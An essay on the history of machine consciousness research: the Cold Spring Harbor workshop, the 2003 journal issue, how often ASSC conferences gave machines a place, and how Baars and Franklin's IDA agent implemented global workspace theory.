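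The opening observation is weaker than it looks. People may suspect clever animals of being conscious because they take cleverness as a sign of consciousness, so the two may go together in people's judgements without going together in the animals. The strength of Holland and Goodman's plan was that they could read everything in their robot. But even if they had found its models making the kind of errors human perception makes in a visual illusion, they would still have needed an argument that the robot experienced anything.

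Holland chaired the fourth session, in which Baars, Franklin and Dehaene spoke one after another. The audience could hear about the global workspace first as a psychological theory, then as a running program, and then as a hypothesis about the brain. Franklin titled his talk "'Conscious' software agents. We've got one running. How conscious is it? I don't know." In *"Conscious" Software Agents*, he called his agent IDA "conscious" only in the sense that it implemented Baars's theory, and he asked how anyone would support or deny the claim that it was truly conscious.

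Aleksander spoke on models of visual consciousness that a robot could use. He later described one such system, VisAw, in Robohub's *Machine consciousness* (2014). VisAw had more than 20,000 simulated neurons and scanned faces through a small artificial fovea, the part of the retina that sees fine detail. It combined these partial views into a whole face. It could also reconstruct a learned face from a partial view, which Aleksander called imagining. He based VisAw on Crick and Koch's theories of the visual cortex and thought clinical neuroscientists could use it to judge how plausible those theories were. He named no neuroscientist who had done so, so the only documented influence is that of Crick and Koch on Aleksander.

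### The camel game and the first conscious computer

The most revealing exchange that Dietrich recorded followed a talk by Psaltis, a Caltech engineer, about a game called Desert Survival. Two players use herds of camels to capture oases, and whoever holds the most at the end wins. Psaltis's graduate student Greg Billock had written a program that tried out different strategies. One successful strategy used an "awareness window", which confined the program's calculations to a small, important part of the board. An intermediate size worked best, because the program missed too much and often lost if the window was too small, and took so long that it missed turns and gave its camels outdated information if the window was too large.

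Clark asked Psaltis whether the computer was conscious because it used the awareness window. "No, not yet; integration is needed," Psaltis replied. Koch then said that the first conscious computer might not differ dramatically from earlier computers, just as the first conscious animal had not differed dramatically from earlier animals. Dietrich took this to imply that perhaps this program was conscious, and reported a moment of silence.

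Koch had a stake in the work, because the abstract for it names both him and Psaltis. This makes his remark less generous to an engineer's machine than it looks on its own. Psaltis and Koch presented the method as a way to control things like robots, buildings and city traffic in real time, when a search for the best possible solution would take too long. The controller instead finds a good solution within a small region of interest, which moves as the situation changes. They likened this to the function that Crick and Koch had proposed for awareness.

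Psaltis and Koch's second example was the bin-packing problem, in which items of various sizes arrive one at a time and have to go into as few containers as possible. A fast method, Next Fit, checks only the container currently open, while Best Fit looks for the container where the item will leave the least space. Their algorithm, Match Fit, packed several items at once and had an adjustable "working memory". On large problems it ran about ten times slower than Next Fit and about a hundred times faster than Best Fit, and it could pack better than Best Fit.

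A brain researcher and an engineer were already collaborating on this work when the workshop began, and their aim was better algorithms. If the method works, that is some reason to think that selecting a little information for intensive processing helps any system that is short of time. It would not show that brains use awareness for this purpose, and there is no claim in the abstract that the program felt anything.

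Dietrich complained that AI researchers have a habit of "hopeful naming", as when they called a program the General Problem Solver although it was not general. He argued that calling part of a program an awareness window does not make the program aware. He also complained that Koch's comparison with animals overlooks how consciousness works. Someone who sees an apple as grey instead of red is still conscious of grey, and even a few bland, incoherent experiences are experiences. Dietrich concluded that consciousness is all or nothing, so the first conscious computer will differ from the one before it much as people differ from rocks.

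That argument may not refute what Koch said. Dietrich accepted that the two computers might behave almost identically and that people would almost certainly fail to notice the difference. Koch could agree with all of this if he meant only that the first conscious computer would look unremarkable. A sharp line between no experience and some experience also doesn't imply that a system just across the line has much experience. The all-or-nothing view was also open to dispute at the workshop, where Cleeremans's title described consciousness and the self as "graded, adaptive phenomena".

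### Imagining any mechanism without consciousness

According to Dietrich, every day ended with the same difficulty. Someone would propose a physical basis for consciousness, but as several participants pointed out, it was always possible to imagine the same thing happening in a brain or computer that wasn't conscious. The proposals included generating language, integrating complex information, controlling the body intentionally, reporting internal states and thinking about one's own thoughts. Listeners could easily picture an unconscious computer doing most of these. Other proposals, such as selfhood and awareness, seemed as mysterious as consciousness itself.

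Either nobody at Banbury had found the right P, or someone had and nobody could recognize it. Dietrich, whose talk was titled "Can a machine be conscious? Sure, but it won't help," believed that people cannot recognize it. He argued that being conscious gives people an intuition that their experiences could be just as they are however the physical world is, and that no physical explanation will ever feel satisfying to a creature with that intuition. Even committed materialists have it, he argued, citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who admits to the intuition but regards it as an illusion. Dietrich therefore thought that a computer could certainly be conscious, and that building one would yield only a "thin" theory.

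If Dietrich is right, the difficulty is no objection to any particular machine, because the intuition would persist even if the proposal were correct. The difficulty also applies to brains, since people can imagine a brain doing whatever Koch or Dehaene might find in it without any experience occurring. The neuroscientists still had a practical advantage, because they could keep matching people's reports with brain activity however unsatisfying the eventual explanation might feel.

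### The show of hands

Koch, who chaired the last session, ended it by asking who would now answer yes to the workshop's question. Holland (2003) recalled in his *Editorial Introduction* that every hand but one went up, "to everyone's astonishment". He took the result to mean that machine consciousness had gone from an interesting philosophical diversion to a real possibility. Dietrich's report, written in the same year as the workshop, does not mention the vote, so the story depends on the memory of Holland, a builder who had helped organize the meeting.

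If Holland remembered correctly and all the speakers stayed to the end, at least eight of the nine neuroscientists and psychologists voted yes. That is good evidence that this group did not find the idea of a conscious machine absurd. It does not show that the builders persuaded them, because, as Holland pointed out, nobody had asked the question at the start. The organizers had also chosen the participants, and people who think a question is silly rarely spend three days discussing it.

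A larger problem is that "yes" commits people to very little. In *Can a machine be conscious?*, a paper for the 2003 issue, Harnad argued that if a machine is any physical system that works by cause and effect, then living organisms are machines. People are conscious, so machines can be conscious, and the remaining question is which kinds can be, and how. A neuroscientist could have raised a hand for this reason while believing that no computer would ever have an experience.

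In his final report on the workshop, which Aleksander quoted in the Robohub article, Koch wrote more specifically that the participants knew of no fundamental law or principle that forbids subjective feelings in artifacts that humans design or evolve. The word "artifacts" excludes people, even if they are machines, though it might include living tissue assembled in a laboratory. But knowing of no law against such feelings in artifacts is not a reason to expect them.

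Neither the vote nor the statement concerned the machines the builders had described. Someone could answer yes to both and still think that IDA was an ordinary program and that Holland and Goodman's robot would never lead to a conscious machine. Koch kept his own answer for some years, and in *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, an article in an engineering magazine, Koch and Tononi (2008) again said yes, in principle, to almost the same question.

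### The journal issue of 2003

Two years after the workshop, Holland edited a double issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* on machine consciousness, which also came out as a book. Imprint Academic, the publisher, lists ten papers after his introduction. Workshop speakers wrote or co-wrote five of them. The other five were by people who had not spoken at Banbury, including Cotterill, Sloman and Stevan Harnad.

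Five of the workshop's seven engineers and computer scientists contributed to its main publication, but only one of the nine neuroscientists and psychologists did: the psychologist Blackmore, who wrote about cultural evolution. Koch, Tononi, Frith, Dehaene, Rolls, Goodale, Baars and Cleeremans did not contribute. They may have been too busy, or Holland may never have asked them, and laboratory scientists would normally have published new results elsewhere. The closest to a brain scientist's contribution was Cotterill's paper on his simulated infant.

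Blackmore, a workshop participant, assessed a builder's approach in *Consciousness in meme machines* (2003). She considered the proposal that a machine would be conscious if it had a global workspace, and referred readers to Franklin's paper in the same issue. She thought the theory incoherent because it treats consciousness as a container that things are either in or out of. Even if someone built such a machine, she argued, nobody could test whether it was conscious, so researchers would have to test the theory by other means.

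Blackmore found none of the usual arguments against conscious machines convincing, and she had her own proposal for making one. She thought that the ordinary sense of being a continuous self with a stream of experiences is an illusion, which ideas and habits create as they spread from person to person by imitation. In her view, a machine that could imitate people would acquire the same illusion and believe that it was conscious. Someone with her position could therefore answer yes to Koch's question and still reject Franklin's program.

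Her objection applies to building a workspace to find out whether it is conscious. Franklin also wanted, more modestly, to use IDA to produce hypotheses about how people deliberate and choose their actions. Psychologists could test those hypotheses on people without settling whether IDA had experiences.

Harnad, by contrast, challenged the assumption that brain data are more trustworthy than behaviour. He pointed out that researchers identify a pattern of brain activity as conscious because the person having it says they feel something or acts as if they do. If a robot said the same things and behaved indistinguishably from a person for a lifetime, he saw no basis for trusting the person's behaviour and dismissing the robot's. Block's discussion of Commander Data suggests one basis for doing so, the robot's different physical make-up, though Block thought this difference too little to settle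 the matter. No robot in 2003 came close to meeting Harnad's standard.

The builders' progress reports were less impressive than their arguments. Legg (2004), in a *Book review* of the volume, was disappointed that none of the engineering projects had many real results. Cotterill hoped that his simulated infant would acquire new reflexes, but it did not seem to have done so. Legg found IDA's results "rather minimal". Holland and Goodman were still working with simulations and had not yet built their planned series of robots. She also noted that the idea of a robot that includes itself in its model of the world was not new.

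Legg thought much better of a theoretical paper by Sloman and the philosopher Ron Chrisley, which bears on the argument between Dietrich and Koch. Sloman and Chrisley suggested that there could be many different designs with many gaps between them, and so many kinds of mind, rather than a single sharp line or a smooth scale between conscious and unconscious things. If so, there might be no single answer to which computer was the first conscious one. Van Ryssen, in *Machine Consciousness*, received the book more warmly, mainly for the variety of its views.

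A neuroscientist who read the issue in 2003 would therefore have found several interesting arguments and very little data. The lack of data is a simpler explanation than hostility for why brain laboratories did not respond, although it is only a guess. Holland and Goodman had run their simulations at Caltech, where Koch worked, and they published without a neuroscientist as co-author. No document from the workshop or the 2003 issue records a new project between a brain laboratory and a builder. The only joint project recorded is Psaltis and Koch's, which they had brought to the workshop.

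The builders kept meeting. Aleksander's 2004 list of machine consciousness conferences begins with Cold Spring Harbor, followed by a 2003 symposium in Memphis at the seventh ASSC conference.

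## Machines at the meetings of the ASSC

Koch and his fellow organizers chose all the speakers at Banbury. The ASSC's annual meetings give a broader picture of the field because members submit most of the talks and posters, but a committee at each meeting decides what the whole audience will hear. The programs of twelve meetings between 1998 and 2025 show how often these committees gave machines a prominent place, and in the society's first decade they hardly ever did.

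### Counting the sessions

The table counts symposia, lectures and tutorials. Lectures are talks that one person gave to the whole meeting, including presidential addresses but not prize talks. Tutorials include the workshops that some meetings offered instead. A session counts if one of its main subjects, judging by its title and any abstract, is a machine that might be conscious or a robot or program that models consciousness. A symposium counts only if this is true of most of its talks. Tutorials on analysing brain scans with machine learning do not count. The last column gives doubtful cases, such as brain simulations that served mainly to explain experiments, or sessions by computer scientists whose titles do not mention machines.

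| Meeting | Symposia | Lectures | Tutorials | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, Bremen | 0 of 3 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| 2000, Brussels | 0 of 4 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 12 | 2 |
| 2003, Memphis | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 10 | 1 |
| 2004, Antwerp | 0 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 8 | 1 |
| 2005, Pasadena (Caltech) | 0 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 7 | 0 |
| 2006, Oxford | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 8 | 0 |
| 2007, Las Vegas | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 8 | 0 |
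| 2010, Toronto | not counted | not counted | 0 of 7 | 1 |
| 2022, Amsterdam | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 9 | 0 |
| 2023, New York | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 10 | 2 |
| 2024, Tokyo | 1 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 10 | 1 |
| 2025, Heraklion | not counted | not counted | 0 of 6 | 0 |

The missing years are 1997, 1999, 2001, 2002, 2008, 2009, 2011 to 2019, 2021 and 2026. ASSC did not meet in 2020 because the organizers had to postpone the meeting planned for Tel Aviv, which they held online a year later (ASSC, *The 24th meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness*, 2021). The gap from 2011 to 2019 matters most, since interest in machines probably began to grow during those years.

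At the ten meetings with complete rows, 7 out of 200 sessions were about machines, and four of those were in Tokyo. From 1998 to 2007, 2 out of 140 were. Including all the doubtful cases would double the total for the ten meetings to 14. Someone else applying the rule might classify a session or two differently, but machines would still be a rare subject at the early meetings.

### Memphis, 2003

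In their announcement for the 1998 meeting in Bremen, the ASSC's first organizers proposed to bring together neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. They did not describe engineering as part of the field, but people who built machines could still submit talks. On the last afternoon, one of five concurrent sessions was on computational models, and in it the roboticist Jun Tani described an experiment on robot learning.

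Two years later in Brussels, Cotterill spoke in a plenary symposium called "Models of Integration", according to ASSC's *Scientific Program* (2000). The other speakers were Tononi and Randall O'Reilly, who models brain circuits on computers. It is hard to tell from the titles whether the symposium was about machines, so it is one of the two doubtful cases for 2000. The other is a workshop by the philosopher Dan Lloyd on the experience of time in recurrent neural networks, whose connections form loops.

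The University of Memphis, where Franklin worked, hosted the seventh meeting in 2003. Franklin chaired the program committee, and the university's computer science department was one of the local organizers. In the meeting's program, ASSC's *Models and Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2003), the organizers promised perspectives from computer science and artificial intelligence as well as from philosophy, neuroscience and psychology.

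One of the five plenary symposia, "Computational Models of Consciousness", ran for two and a half hours on the afternoon of 1 June, with nothing else scheduled at the same time. Sloman went first, asking what kind of virtual machine (one that exists as running software) is capable of human consciousness. Aleksander followed with "Is it conscious? A question of mechanism." Cleeremans, a psychologist, spoke third. His title, "The search for the computational correlates of consciousness", adapted the name of Crick and Koch's program. Aleksander put this symposium second on his list of machine consciousness conferences, but it was part of the society's main program and not a separate event for builders.

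Franklin had spoken the day before, in the symposium on global workspace theory. Baars opened it by reviewing recent evidence from the brain, Franklin presented testable hypotheses derived from IDA, and Dehaene's colleague Lionel Naccache discussed automatic processes. The talks followed almost the same sequence as those in the session Holland chaired at Banbury. Only one of the three Memphis talks was about a machine, so the symposium appears in the table as a doubtful case.

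This was the best meeting of the society's first decade for builders, but they were still a minority. The other plenary symposia were on binocular rivalry, feedback in the brain and animal consciousness. None of the ten workshops taught how to build or program a model. Matthias Scheutz's talk "What is it like to be an artificial agent?" was in a session headed "Miscellaneous", between talks on the placebo response and mental images. The program records only titles, so it is evidence of what Franklin's committee considered worth the whole audience's time, but not of how the audience responded.

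The broad definition of the field did not last. In the ASSC (2012) handbook, the organizers again listed the constituent themes as philosophy, psychology and neuroscience.

### Six posters in Antwerp

The 2004 meeting in Antwerp, a year after Memphis, had no plenary symposium on machines. The full ASSC program lists only one satellite symposium, on coma and impaired consciousness, with Baars among its eleven main speakers. If builders of conscious machines met in Antwerp that week, they did so outside the society's program.

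The machine builders did have six posters, which the program lists one after another in Saturday's lunchtime session. Chella and two colleagues presented a project on a "conscious robotic hand", Aleksander offered "Axioms Against Zombies", and Joscha Bach outlined an AI perspective on consciousness. Holland and Magdalena Kogutowska had a poster on robots, cognition and consciousness. Shanahan and Baars applied the global workspace to the frame problem, an old AI problem of how a reasoning system can work out what an action affects without checking everything it knows. Franklin and Baars described the role of consciousness in a repeating cycle of thought. Baars, who co-wrote two of the six posters, was the only ASSC founder among the authors.

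A poster is a much smaller opportunity than a plenary talk. The authors stand beside a board and explain their work to whoever stops. In this case, those people were also eating lunch. Still, the committee had accepted the posters for the main conference, where neuroscientists could see them.

Dehaene's hour-long keynote to the whole audience gave a computer model its most prominent place at the Antwerp meeting. In it, he described how he had simulated his workspace theory and tested it in experiments. The builders also used simulations, but Dehaene could present his alongside experiments from his own laboratory. The keynote is a doubtful case in the table because the simulation served those experiments.

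Researchers who had built machines also got speaking slots for work in the field's usual disciplines. Cotterill co-wrote a talk about the premotor cortex in the session on neural correlates, and Chrisley, who worked with Sloman, spoke about higher-order theories in a philosophy session.

### Caltech in 2005, and whether the host explains the difference

Koch chaired the 2005 meeting at Caltech, which more than 250 people attended. The four plenary symposia in the ASSC program covered visual aftereffects, the perception of space and time, hypnosis, and research by winners of a prize for consciousness research; none concerned machines. Aleksander had two posters in the main conference and a talk at a satellite meeting the day after it.

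Both posters took up theories that psychologists were debating. In one, Aleksander and Helen Morton discussed Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë's proposal that seeing consists in knowing how one's movements change what reaches the senses. On this view the brain needs no inner picture, because the world is always there to consult. Aleksander and Morton objected that people also act on what they imagine, which is not there to consult. They proposed adding two mechanisms. The first stores each movement together with the sensory input that followed it, and so builds a reconstruction of the world. The second records what the system attends to in that reconstruction and can then generate plans by itself. They promised to demonstrate simulations at the poster.

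The other poster, with Rabinder Lee, was about free will. Benjamin Libet had found that brain activity for a spontaneous finger movement begins about a third of a second before people are aware of willing the movement, and the psychologist Daniel Wegner had concluded that the feeling of causing one's actions is an illusion. Aleksander and Lee built a model in which a system cycles consciously through its options, each of which brings back memories of emotions. An unconscious mechanism adds up how much the system wants each option, with a random element to break ties. When the total for one option crosses a threshold, the system acts on that option. Unconscious activity therefore comes before the action, as Libet found, but the action still follows from a choice among options the system is aware of.

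At the satellite meeting, Aleksander spoke about the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, and used the flips as a clue to how visual consciousness works. Koch spoke about the perception of motion in the same afternoon session. By then Aleksander was clearly trying to answer the field's own questions, but he mostly presented this work in posters.

The obvious explanation for the contrast with Memphis is that Franklin built machines and Koch recorded from brains. Organizers seem to have followed their own interests. Baars, Franklin and Cleeremans, three of the eight members of the Memphis committee, spoke in that meeting's plenary symposia. Three of the eight committee members at Caltech did the same, Koch on the visual cortex and Leopold and Shinsuke Shimojo on visual aftereffects.

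But the host was probably only part of the explanation. Koch was not hostile to the subject. He had organized the Banbury workshop four years earlier and had published his thoughts about a robot with "proto-consciousness" the year before. His committee also had less control over the symposia than the comparison suggests, because it chose three of the four from proposals that members had sent in. Koch and Patrick Wilken wrote in their welcome that the successful proposals introduced issues that earlier meetings had only touched on. A proposal on machines would have done badly by that standard, because they had been the subject of a plenary symposium two years earlier. It is also possible that no builder sent one in. The program does not list the rejected proposals, so it cannot show whether Koch's committee turned any on machines down.

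### Oxford, Las Vegas and Toronto

The 2006 meeting in Oxford is a second reason to doubt that builders needed one of their own in charge. Geraint Rees, a neuroscientist, chaired the program committee, and one of the eight tutorials was "Machine models of consciousness", taught by Aleksander, Chrisley and Shanahan. Their abstract in ASSC's *10th Gathering* (2006) arranges the work of several laboratories along a scale. The scale runs from purely functional models, such as Franklin's, where an observer attributes consciousness to a machine because of what it does, to models that follow the brain's anatomy closely and are meant to address experience itself. The tutorial reached only the people who registered for it, and it competed with three others, on magnetic brain stimulation, animal consciousness and higher-order theories.

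Aleksander also brought a poster on the framework for consciousness that Crick and Koch had published in 2003. He broadly agreed with its intuitions but thought it left too much undefined. Crick and Koch wrote that the front of the brain "looks at" the back. Aleksander proposed treating each area as a network with inputs, outputs and internal states, so that "looking at" would mean that one network controls how another moves from state to state. He found their idea of a "coalition" of active neurons ambiguous and preferred to speak of the whole pattern of firing in an area. He argued that a computer simulation could check the theory once such terms were defined.

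The poster applied the builders' case for engineering clarity directly to the leading neuroscientific program. Koch had spoken in a symposium that morning, but it is unknown whether he stopped at the poster.

The next year, in Las Vegas, the symposia, lectures and tutorials no longer covered machines, though one poster addressed the computational complexity of a visually conscious machine. The organizers, Susana Martinez-Conde and Stephen Macknik, gave two hours on Sunday evening to five stage magicians, including Teller of Penn & Teller and a professional pickpocket. In ASSC's *11th Annual Meeting* (2007), they explained that magicians know how to manipulate attention and awareness, and that researchers could learn to do the same in the laboratory. Magic could therefore help with experiments on people in a way that robots generally could not.

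In 2010 Aleksander returned with Gamez to teach a tutorial in Toronto titled "Informational Measures of Consciousness: Integration, Causality and State Structures" (ASSC, 2010). Both were builders, but the tutorial is another doubtful case because its subject also interested brain researchers and its title does not refer to machines.

### Machines return to the program

The society was discussing machines again by 2018, when its meeting in Krakow (not in the table) included a symposium on consciousness and AI. The speakers were the philosophers Lisa Miracchi and Susan Schneider and the neuroscientists Hakwan Lau and Ryota Kanai.

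In Amsterdam four years later, the philosopher Tim Bayne gave a keynote called "Organoids, Androids and the Consciousness Club". According to his abstract in the ASSC (2022) program, he considered whether people might create conscious beings by growing brain tissue from human cells or by developing descendants of AI systems such as AlphaZero. He asked whether creating such beings would be morally acceptable and how people should treat them. Few members presented their own work on the subject. Two of the 79 entries in the Thursday poster session were under the heading "Animal and machine consciousness".

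The 2023 meeting in New York is harder to classify. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gave a keynote by video link, but its title, "Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States", and the opening of its abstract in ASSC's *List of Abstracts* (2023) are about conscious states in general. The other doubtful case is a tutorial on mathematical consciousness science, whose teachers included the computer scientist Lenore Blum. None of the six symposia concerned machines. One of the 24 concurrent sessions was on artificial intelligence, according to ASSC's *26th Annual Meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness* (2023).

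The 2024 Tokyo meeting had more on machines than any other in the table. Its chair, Kanai, had talked at Caltech in 2005 about how visual motion makes time seem to pass more slowly, and was now at Araya, a technology company. The ASSC (2024) program lists a symposium, "Blueprints for Machine Consciousness", in which he spoke with Blum, Johannes Kleiner and Joscha Bach. Bach had presented a poster in Antwerp twenty years before. Tani, whose robot experiment had been in a side session in Bremen, gave the opening keynote, on what robots with simulated neural networks can teach about the autonomy of consciousness. The philosopher Susanna Schellenberg gave another keynote, on subjective perspectives in humans and AI, and Robert Long and Jonathan Simon taught a tutorial on current AI systems.

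The Tokyo meeting supports the idea that the host matters, since both symposia counted in the table were held when the person in charge worked on machines. But the evidence is weak, because there are only two cases and Krakow had its AI symposium without a builder as host. By 2024 hundreds of millions of people were also talking to language models, which would have given any organizer a reason to include the subject. The Tokyo symposium was less prominent than the one in Memphis in one respect: it was held at the same time as another, on brain dynamics. The next morning, the main auditorium hosted a debate on functionalism, with Seth and Block among the speakers. The debate bears directly on whether a computer could be conscious, but its title does not mention machines, so it is the last of the doubtful cases.

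None of the seven builders who dominated the earlier surveys of machine consciousness gave a lecture, symposium talk or tutorial at the meetings of 2022, 2023 or 2024. Some had retired long before. Tani, Bach and Blum spoke about designing conscious machines, but Bayne and Long discussed AI systems that companies had made for other purposes. The higher count is therefore only partly due to the society's late welcome of the builders. The increase may not last, since the *Conference Agenda* (2025) for Heraklion lists six tutorials, and the only one about AI was on using machine learning safely in consciousness research.

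### What people at the meetings believed

Francken and colleagues distributed a questionnaire at the society's meetings in Krakow and in London, Ontario, which ASSC's *Past Conferences* lists under 2018 and 2019. Of the 166 people whose answers they analysed, 67.1% said that machines could have consciousness.

The sample was limited to people who attended one of two meetings and chose to fill in a questionnaire, and they may have differed from those who did not. Respondents included students as well as professors, and philosophers as well as neuroscientists, so the survey was not a poll of neuroscientists alone. Some at Krakow may have answered just after listening to a symposium on AI. The survey also took place more than a decade after the meetings at which builders were trying to get a hearing, and opinion could have changed considerably in between.

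The word "could" also commits people to as little as raising a hand did at Banbury. Still, the result rules out that most of these respondents considered the idea absurd.

The respondents also preferred subjective reports as a way to measure consciousness, which helps explain how two-thirds of them could accept conscious machines when so few sessions dealt with the subject. Because a machine's report proves so little, a researcher who held both opinions would think a conscious machine was possible but have no accepted way to study one. That researcher could answer yes on the questionnaire and return to experiments on people without any prejudice against engineers.

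### Did the field avoid machines to protect its standing?

A less flattering explanation is that consciousness scientists kept machines at a distance to protect their reputations. They already had trouble persuading other neuroscientists that their subject was respectable, and talk of conscious robots would have made that harder. A prudent committee would therefore have preferred a symposium on vision to one on machines.

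Decent evidence supports the first step of this argument. In 2018 Michel, Fleming, Lau and colleagues published *An Informal Internet Survey on the Current State of Consciousness Science*, with answers from 249 people, about 40% of them experts in the field. Most respondents thought that funding and jobs were harder to get in consciousness research than in other parts of neuroscience, and overall they rated the field's work as less rigorous. Anyone who came across the survey online could take part, and people with a grievance about jobs may have been keener to do so. It also measured perceptions rather than actual grants or appointments.

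The survey gives much less support to the second step, that researchers responded by avoiding machines. It was about the field's prospects, and a worried researcher could react in many ways, such as by running larger experiments. Michel and colleagues also found no relation between thinking that the field lacked rigour and thinking that its jobs and funding were hard to get. If people were losing funding and jobs because of a reputation for weak work, one would expect the two opinions to be correlated.

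Machine sessions may have been rare because few people in the field had the training to build machines, and so few proposed sessions about them. Only 4% of the survey's respondents were computer scientists, close to the 3.5% share of machine sessions at the ten fully counted meetings. The match is partly coincidence, because the survey did not sample the society's members and the share was only 1.4% up to 2007. Even so, an unbiased organizer would not have found many builders to invite. Builders may have been few because others had made them unwelcome, and neither the survey nor the programs can rule that out.

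The programs contain some evidence against the argument from standing. A committee anxious about respectability would probably not have met in a Las Vegas casino and given the evening to magicians. The committees in Antwerp, Pasadena and Oxford also accepted the builders' posters, when rejecting them would have been the simplest way to avoid embarrassment. A defender of the argument could reply that posters attract little notice, that everyone knew the magicians were there to help with research on attention, and that machines were acceptable as long as they stayed inconspicuous. This fits the years from 2004 to 2007 quite well, but it fits Memphis badly, where the society put Sloman and Aleksander before the whole meeting at a time when its standing was, if anything, lower.

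There is almost no direct evidence about motive. Lau's recollections come closest, since he described both the taboo on the "c-word" and the wish for a more conventional meeting than Tucson. But the taboo covered all consciousness research, and members disliked Tucson's loose speculation, which a builder with a working program could claim to avoid. No program, survey or recollection discussed here records a committee rejecting a session on machines because of how it would look. In 2005 and 2006, the organizers received many more proposals than they could use. The lists of rejected proposals might show whether builders asked for a symposium and were refused, but the organizers published only the ones they accepted.

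## Baars and Franklin: a psychological theory turned into software

Bernard Baars, one of the ASSC's founders, published several papers with Stan Franklin between 2003 and 2013, in which they treated Franklin's software as a detailed version of Baars's own theory. These papers are much better evidence than a conference program of what a scientist went on to do with a builder's ideas.

### A theory that began in AI

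Baars set out global workspace theory in a 1988 book. He wanted to explain how a brain that does an enormous number of things at once, nearly all of them unconsciously, produces a stream of consciousness that holds very little at a time. He proposed that the brain consists of many specialized processes that work in parallel and rarely communicate directly. They form coalitions that compete for access to a shared workspace of limited capacity. The winning coalition broadcasts its message to all the other processes, and any process that can help responds. Habits can run without this broadcast, but a new or difficult problem may need a combination of processes that have never worked together.

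Baars compared the arrangement to a theater. Attention is a spotlight on the stage, and only what it lights is conscious. The specialized processes are the audience in the dark, and they all receive the same message. Other unconscious processes, which Baars calls contexts, shape what appears on the stage without appearing there themselves. They include a person's current goals and the brain's maps of space.

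The design of global workspace theory came from computer science. Baars (2005) writes in *Global workspace theory of consciousness* that Allen Newell and his co-workers first showed that several specialized programs could share a "blackboard" and together solve problems that none could solve alone. Baars connected this architecture with evidence about conscious and unconscious processes in people. Franklin brought the design back to computer science when he wrote a program based on the theory. Those origins probably made the collaboration easier than it would have been with a theory about, say, neurons firing in synchrony.

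### One e-mail through IDA

IDA stands for Intelligent Distribution Agent. "Distribution" is the US Navy's word for giving sailors new posts when their tours of duty end. About 280 people, called detailers, did this work when Franklin built the program. Franklin explains in *An Autonomous Software Agent for Navy Personnel Work* that IDA had to read a sailor's e-mail, consult several databases, follow some sixty Navy policies, limit moving costs and try to negotiate a job the sailor would accept.

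Suppose that an aircraft technician writes in, giving a name, social security number and pay grade, and asks for a new post on the West Coast. Franklin's account of the program, combined with the nine-step cycle in Baars and Franklin (2003), in *How conscious experience and working memory interact*, gives roughly this sequence:

1. **Perception.** IDA receives only strings of characters. Small programs called codelets, each with one simple job, search for particular pieces of text. When a codelet finds its piece, it activates a point in a network of linked concepts, and the network settles on an interpretation. IDA can do without a full grammatical analysis because the messages fall into a few dozen types with fairly predictable content.
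2. **Memory.** IDA writes the interpretation to a temporary store, which automatically triggers the retrieval of related items from two other memories, one for recent events and one for the long term. None of this counts as conscious yet.
3. **Competition.** Attention codelets monitor the store, each for a particular kind of situation. One that detects its situation, such as a request for a new post, joins with the codelets that carry the details. This coalition competes with any others on the strength of its activation, a number that stands for its current importance.
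4. **Broadcast.** IDA sends the winning coalition's content to every codelet in the system and also records it in the memory for recent events. Only one coalition can win at a time.
5. **Recruitment.** The codelets that can use the broadcast information respond. A name and social security number, for instance, are what IDA needs to look up a personnel record. The responding codelets set up a sequence of possible behaviours, fill in the details and add activation to them.
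6. **Action.** IDA carries out the behaviour with the highest activation, provided that its preconditions are met and its activation exceeds a threshold. A further codelet checks the result and, if something has gone wrong, competes to have the failure broadcast.

One pass through the cycle might only fetch the technician's record, so finding a job takes many passes. IDA first searches the Navy's list of vacancies for jobs that meet the absolute requirements. It gives each one a fitness score, a weighted sum of how well the job does on issues such as moving costs or a policy that sea duty should follow shore duty. Starting with the fittest job, it builds a timetable of departure, leave, travel, any training and arrival. If the sailor would arrive too many months outside the permitted period, IDA tries another departure date or eventually drops the job.

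Attention codelets with different preferences then decide which job to offer. One might give most weight to low moving costs and propose the second job on the list. If no other codelet objects or proposes a different job before a timer runs out, IDA makes the offer. Franklin took this rule from William James, who thought that the idea of an action leads to the action unless an opposing idea comes to mind. Two codelets could go on making rival proposals forever, so each repeated proposal has less activation than the last and the timer gets shorter.

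Franklin describes the shortening timer as losing patience. IDA's design also included emotions, which according to Gamez were guilt at sending orders late, frustration at not understanding a message and anxiety about failing to persuade a sailor. Dietrich had complained at Banbury about this sort of "hopeful naming". Franklin was more careful with the word "conscious", which he kept in quotation marks.

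The Navy changed its plans before IDA was put to use. Franklin had expected to produce a version for each community of sailors, but two years into the five-year project the Navy asked instead for a system with a separate agent for each of its more than 300,000 sailors. Franklin's team finished IDA as groundwork for that system. He could therefore report only tests in which detailers played sailors, not exchanges with sailors who were seeking posts. Franklin, Baars and colleagues wrote in *The Role of Consciousness in Memory* (2005) that IDA had matched the human detailers' performance. That would be impressive engineering, but it is not evidence about how people think, since a program can do a detailer's job without working as a detailer's mind does.

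### What Baars and Franklin claimed together

The 2003 paper appeared as an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, a journal that many neuroscientists read. It concerns working memory, the system that keeps information available for a few seconds while a person uses it. The standard model, by Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch, did not specify what consciousness contributes. Baars and Franklin noticed that people can accurately report every active operation in the model, such as taking in a number, rehearsing it and recalling it. Accurate report is also the usual evidence of consciousness, and they argued that this was not a coincidence. In their view, conscious contents recruit the unconscious routines that carry out most of the processing.

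Baars and Franklin used IDA's cycle to analyse two tasks. In the first, someone sees a seven-digit telephone number and has to remember it for thirty seconds. Unconscious codelets produce the number as inner speech. The inner voice then goes through perception much as a real voice would, and the person becomes conscious of it only when it wins the competition and the system broadcasts it. The cycle repeats until the thirty seconds are up. In the second task, someone has to visualize their front door and say whether the doorknob is on the left or the right. On their analysis, the person becomes conscious of their answer only by hearing themselves give it. They added that someone who wanted to lie would need further cycles to bring the answer to consciousness first.

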